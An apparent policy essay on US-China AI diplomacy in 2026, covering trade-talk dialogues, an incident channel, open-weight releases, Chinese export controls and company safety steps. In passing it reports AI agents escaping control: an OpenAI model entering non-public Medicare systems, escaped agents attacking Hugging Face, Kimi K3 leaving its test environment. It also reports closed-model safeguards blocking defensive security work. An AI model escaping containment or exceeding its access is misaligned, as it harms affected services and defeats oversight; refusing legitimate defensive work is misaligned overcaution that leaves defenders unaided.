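Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on Sunday 20 September, during a round of trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, after three paragraphs on trade. China's commerce ministry described the conversation as the first on AI under the trade-talks mechanism, which probably explains why Roytburg called it the countries' first AI dialogue. The officials who discuss AI risk under this arrangement also negotiate tariffs and technology restrictions, so either side could easily delay progress on one subject to win concessions on another.

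On 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Hours later Xi stood beside him and spoke of keeping AI under human control, which Roytburg saw as more cooperative. But a leader can insist on human control and still want developers to go as fast as they can, so Trump may have described Beijing's position correctly.

At the end of Xi's visit, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced the standing dialogue and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the announcement. They are almost identical, except that the White House promised the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese government promised it "in November".

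Two months later, neither government had explained who would staff the channel, which incidents to report or what to do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Xiao had warned of the same danger in May.

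In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. If an American model did this to a Chinese hospital network, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an intelligence operation, and a warning from Washington would help only if they believed it.

#### The November meeting

It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and discussed AI, but neither government seems to have published a date, a list of participants or any results for a separate session between officials.

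Xi and Trump's discussion of AI produced little that anyone could check. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for human control and for coordination against safety risks. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump gave no details.

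Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, though "involved" could mean as little as approving a plan drawn up by an AI. Xinhua's account doesn't mention this result, which also has no bearing on how fast companies develop AI. A day before Bessent's interview, at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

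### How American observers judged the talks

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expected little from the talks before they began. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and he recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or were derailed by unrelated disputes.

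The Geneva round supports their pessimism, but McGuire's remedy would make his prediction hard to test. Graylin and colleagues found in July that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as China's main grievance. If Washington tightens the controls and Beijing then refuses to cooperate on safety, the refusal could be a sign of bad faith or simply a response to the controls.

Under the opposite approach, which Carnegie calls "chips for safety", Washington would ease the controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. But China would keep the chips even if it later broke those commitments, and American officials might not find out about the breach.

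Other Americans support dialogue for reasons that don't depend on Chinese caution. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, was among those who valued talks as a source of intelligence, including on how to exploit China's vulnerabilities. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University asked only that the two leaders acknowledge a risk to both countries, which would give their officials political room to do more. The summits met that standard, but Thorbecke, who had hoped for more, called the military agreement "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation".

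### Why a country that is behind may refuse a freeze

A freeze would affect the two countries differently because American developers are ahead. If Chinese developers were eight months behind when everyone stopped, they would stay eight months behind for as long as the freeze lasted, while the Americans went on selling better products. Beijing would therefore have reason to refuse even if it took the risks very seriously.

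If both countries instead agreed to cap capability at the level the best American models had already reached, American developers would wait there and Chinese developers would catch up about eight months later. An American slowdown with no Chinese commitment would also narrow the gap. So if the United States slowed down, China might do the same, but only after catching up. Chinese officials have not publicly said whether they would accept either kind of limit, and it would help to specify which one is on offer when asking them.

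Rules on misuse are easier to accept for a country that is behind in AI. Criminals can use AI to attack Chinese power companies as well as American ones, and a warning about such an attack doesn't change who has the better models. Chinese officials also worry about this kind of harm. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that Minister of State Security Chen Yixin, in his September essay, put threats to social stability first and cyber threats second, and didn't mention human extinction.

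However, if officials took Bessent's goal for the talks literally, China would have to stop openly releasing its best models, because a strict rule would bar powerful models from reaching non-state actors. Accepting such a rule would be much stronger evidence of Beijing's caution than attending a dialogue.

### Open weights and the October export controls

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day before Xi's speech in Shanghai. Moonshot called it the largest open-weight system yet, and independent evaluators ranked it behind only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on several combined benchmarks, according to AKE's *China* (2026). The release is probably the strongest evidence that China is not being cautious, because Moonshot can't take the weights back if someone finds a dangerous use for them.

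Companies have several reasons for open release that have little to do with safety. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* mentions publicity, goodwill, and the hope of attracting investors and staff. Open release also helps developers that are short of chips and struggle to serve users while training their next model, because other people can run the model on their own hardware. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* points out that the government benefits too, since open models spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries. The same article predicts that Beijing will manage the risks by placing models in tiers with different rules.

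Open release also has a safety argument in its favour. Clement Delangue runs Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's escaped agents attacked in July. He told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend the platform with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model instead. Hugging Face depends on open models, so he isn't neutral, but his example shows that safeguards can hinder defenders.

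Concordia AI wants to make open release safer rather than end it. Its November advice to developers called for stricter warning levels but left out loss of control, because it lacked evidence that open release makes that risk worse. Thorbecke has since described tests in which a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University found the "basic building blocks" of loss of control in five leading open-weight models. The finding makes the omission harder to defend, though it doesn't quite show that open release worsens the risk, since closed models may contain the same building blocks.

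Since June, Chinese officials had been considering limits on foreign access to the best models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) describes closed-door talks, led by the commerce ministry, with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. According to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), officials also discussed treating the theft or leak of Chinese AI technology as a national security offence.

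The commerce ministry published its draft export controls on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover 23 AI technologies and that one stated aim is to prevent misuse. But the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, simplifies licensing for open-source exports, and lets foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps. Concordia AI said the controls were "not the end of open weight", and these provisions support that reading.

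The exemptions for open models also make it unlikely that Beijing's main motive is preventing misuse. A government worried mainly about foreign hackers would first restrict the models that any hacker can download. The exemptions make more sense if Beijing mainly wants to stop rivals from acquiring technology that its companies have kept private, while its open models continue to spread. Still, even simplified licensing could let officials examine a model before its weights leave the country, and they could use that power more strictly later.

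### What Chinese developers changed

Thorbecke argues that leading Chinese companies had become more serious about safety by the end of November and cites most of the steps in the table. The ByteDance entry comes from a headline in Concordia AI's 15 October newsletter. The right-hand column gives a plausible motive other than caution, though none of the companies has confirmed one.

| Company | Step | Another possible reason |
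|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Reviewed GLM-5.3's security and released its weights in stages | It can sell access before others can run the model |
| Moonshot | Reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro | It wants to avoid American restrictions after Kimi K3 left its test environment |
| ByteDance | Set up a new safety department | It needs staff to satisfy content regulators |
| Tencent | Published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with outside tests of frontier risks | Business customers want documentation |
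| DeepSeek | Paid an outside body to test whether V4 Pro could escape human control | It wants to reassure foreign users |
| Alibaba | Added safeguards to its flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed | It can charge for the closed version |

A step is better evidence of caution when the company loses something by taking it. Moonshot probably lost the most, because it gave up some of its model's ability to find software flaws, which security firms will pay for. Z.ai and Alibaba may have lost little by delaying or withholding weights. ByteDance's department will matter if it can stop a launch, but a headline isn't enough to tell whether it can.

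The companies may also have acted because they expected stricter rules from their own government. At the time, Beijing was drafting export controls and planning legislation to cover the whole life cycle of AI. If so, the steps are less evidence of the companies' own fears than of the state's ability to influence them, which foreign governments would find at least as useful to know about. However, all six steps concern how companies test, release or document their models. They don't amount to a slowdown because none of them delays the training of the next model.

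Chinese companies were less open with American officials. In July members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai on the commission's first such trip in seven years. Leading technology companies declined to meet them. Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice-chairman, called this "itself a data point" (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*).

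The missed meeting is weak evidence about safety. The commission reports to Congress on China's military and technological development, and its members arrived just as Washington was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models. A company's lawyers could easily have advised against the meeting, or officials could have discouraged it as part of the more selective approach to AI diplomacy that analysts described to Razdan. Either way, foreigners lost a chance to question developers directly and so depend more on intermediaries such as Concordia AI.

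### American conduct by the same standard

Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology hedge fund, sees "more similarities than differences" between China and the United States on AI safety, according to AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). The conduct of their companies is at least equally hard to interpret. If Z.ai gets no credit for a staged release because it can sell access in the meantime, American companies should get none for keeping their models closed, because they sell access to them. Roytburg notes that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the testing and verification rules that Anthropic and OpenAI want.

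The motives for American export controls are just as unclear. RANE reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models. Officials may have feared cyberattacks, wanted to keep a technological advantage, or both, and the same motives could explain the Chinese draft.

American conduct has given Chinese observers plenty of reasons for suspicion. A research centre at Fudan University noted that Congress was working on tighter limits on chipmaking equipment around the time of the May summit. On 14 May, while the leaders were meeting, Anthropic published a report on how Chinese laboratories could exploit loopholes in the existing controls. On 12 November, China Daily complained in an editorial that Washington was calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen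 meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres.

Some American actions do suggest restraint. The US government reviews advanced models before release under a scheme that the German Marshall Fund describes as strict but nominally voluntary. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that AI systems able to improve themselves will require international cooperation. In saying so, he called on others to join in but did not promise to slow down.

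Trump has rejected a slowdown much more clearly than Xi has. He told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and wrote that whoever wins AI wins. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chinese officials would find little in these statements to suggest that the United States would slow down if China did.
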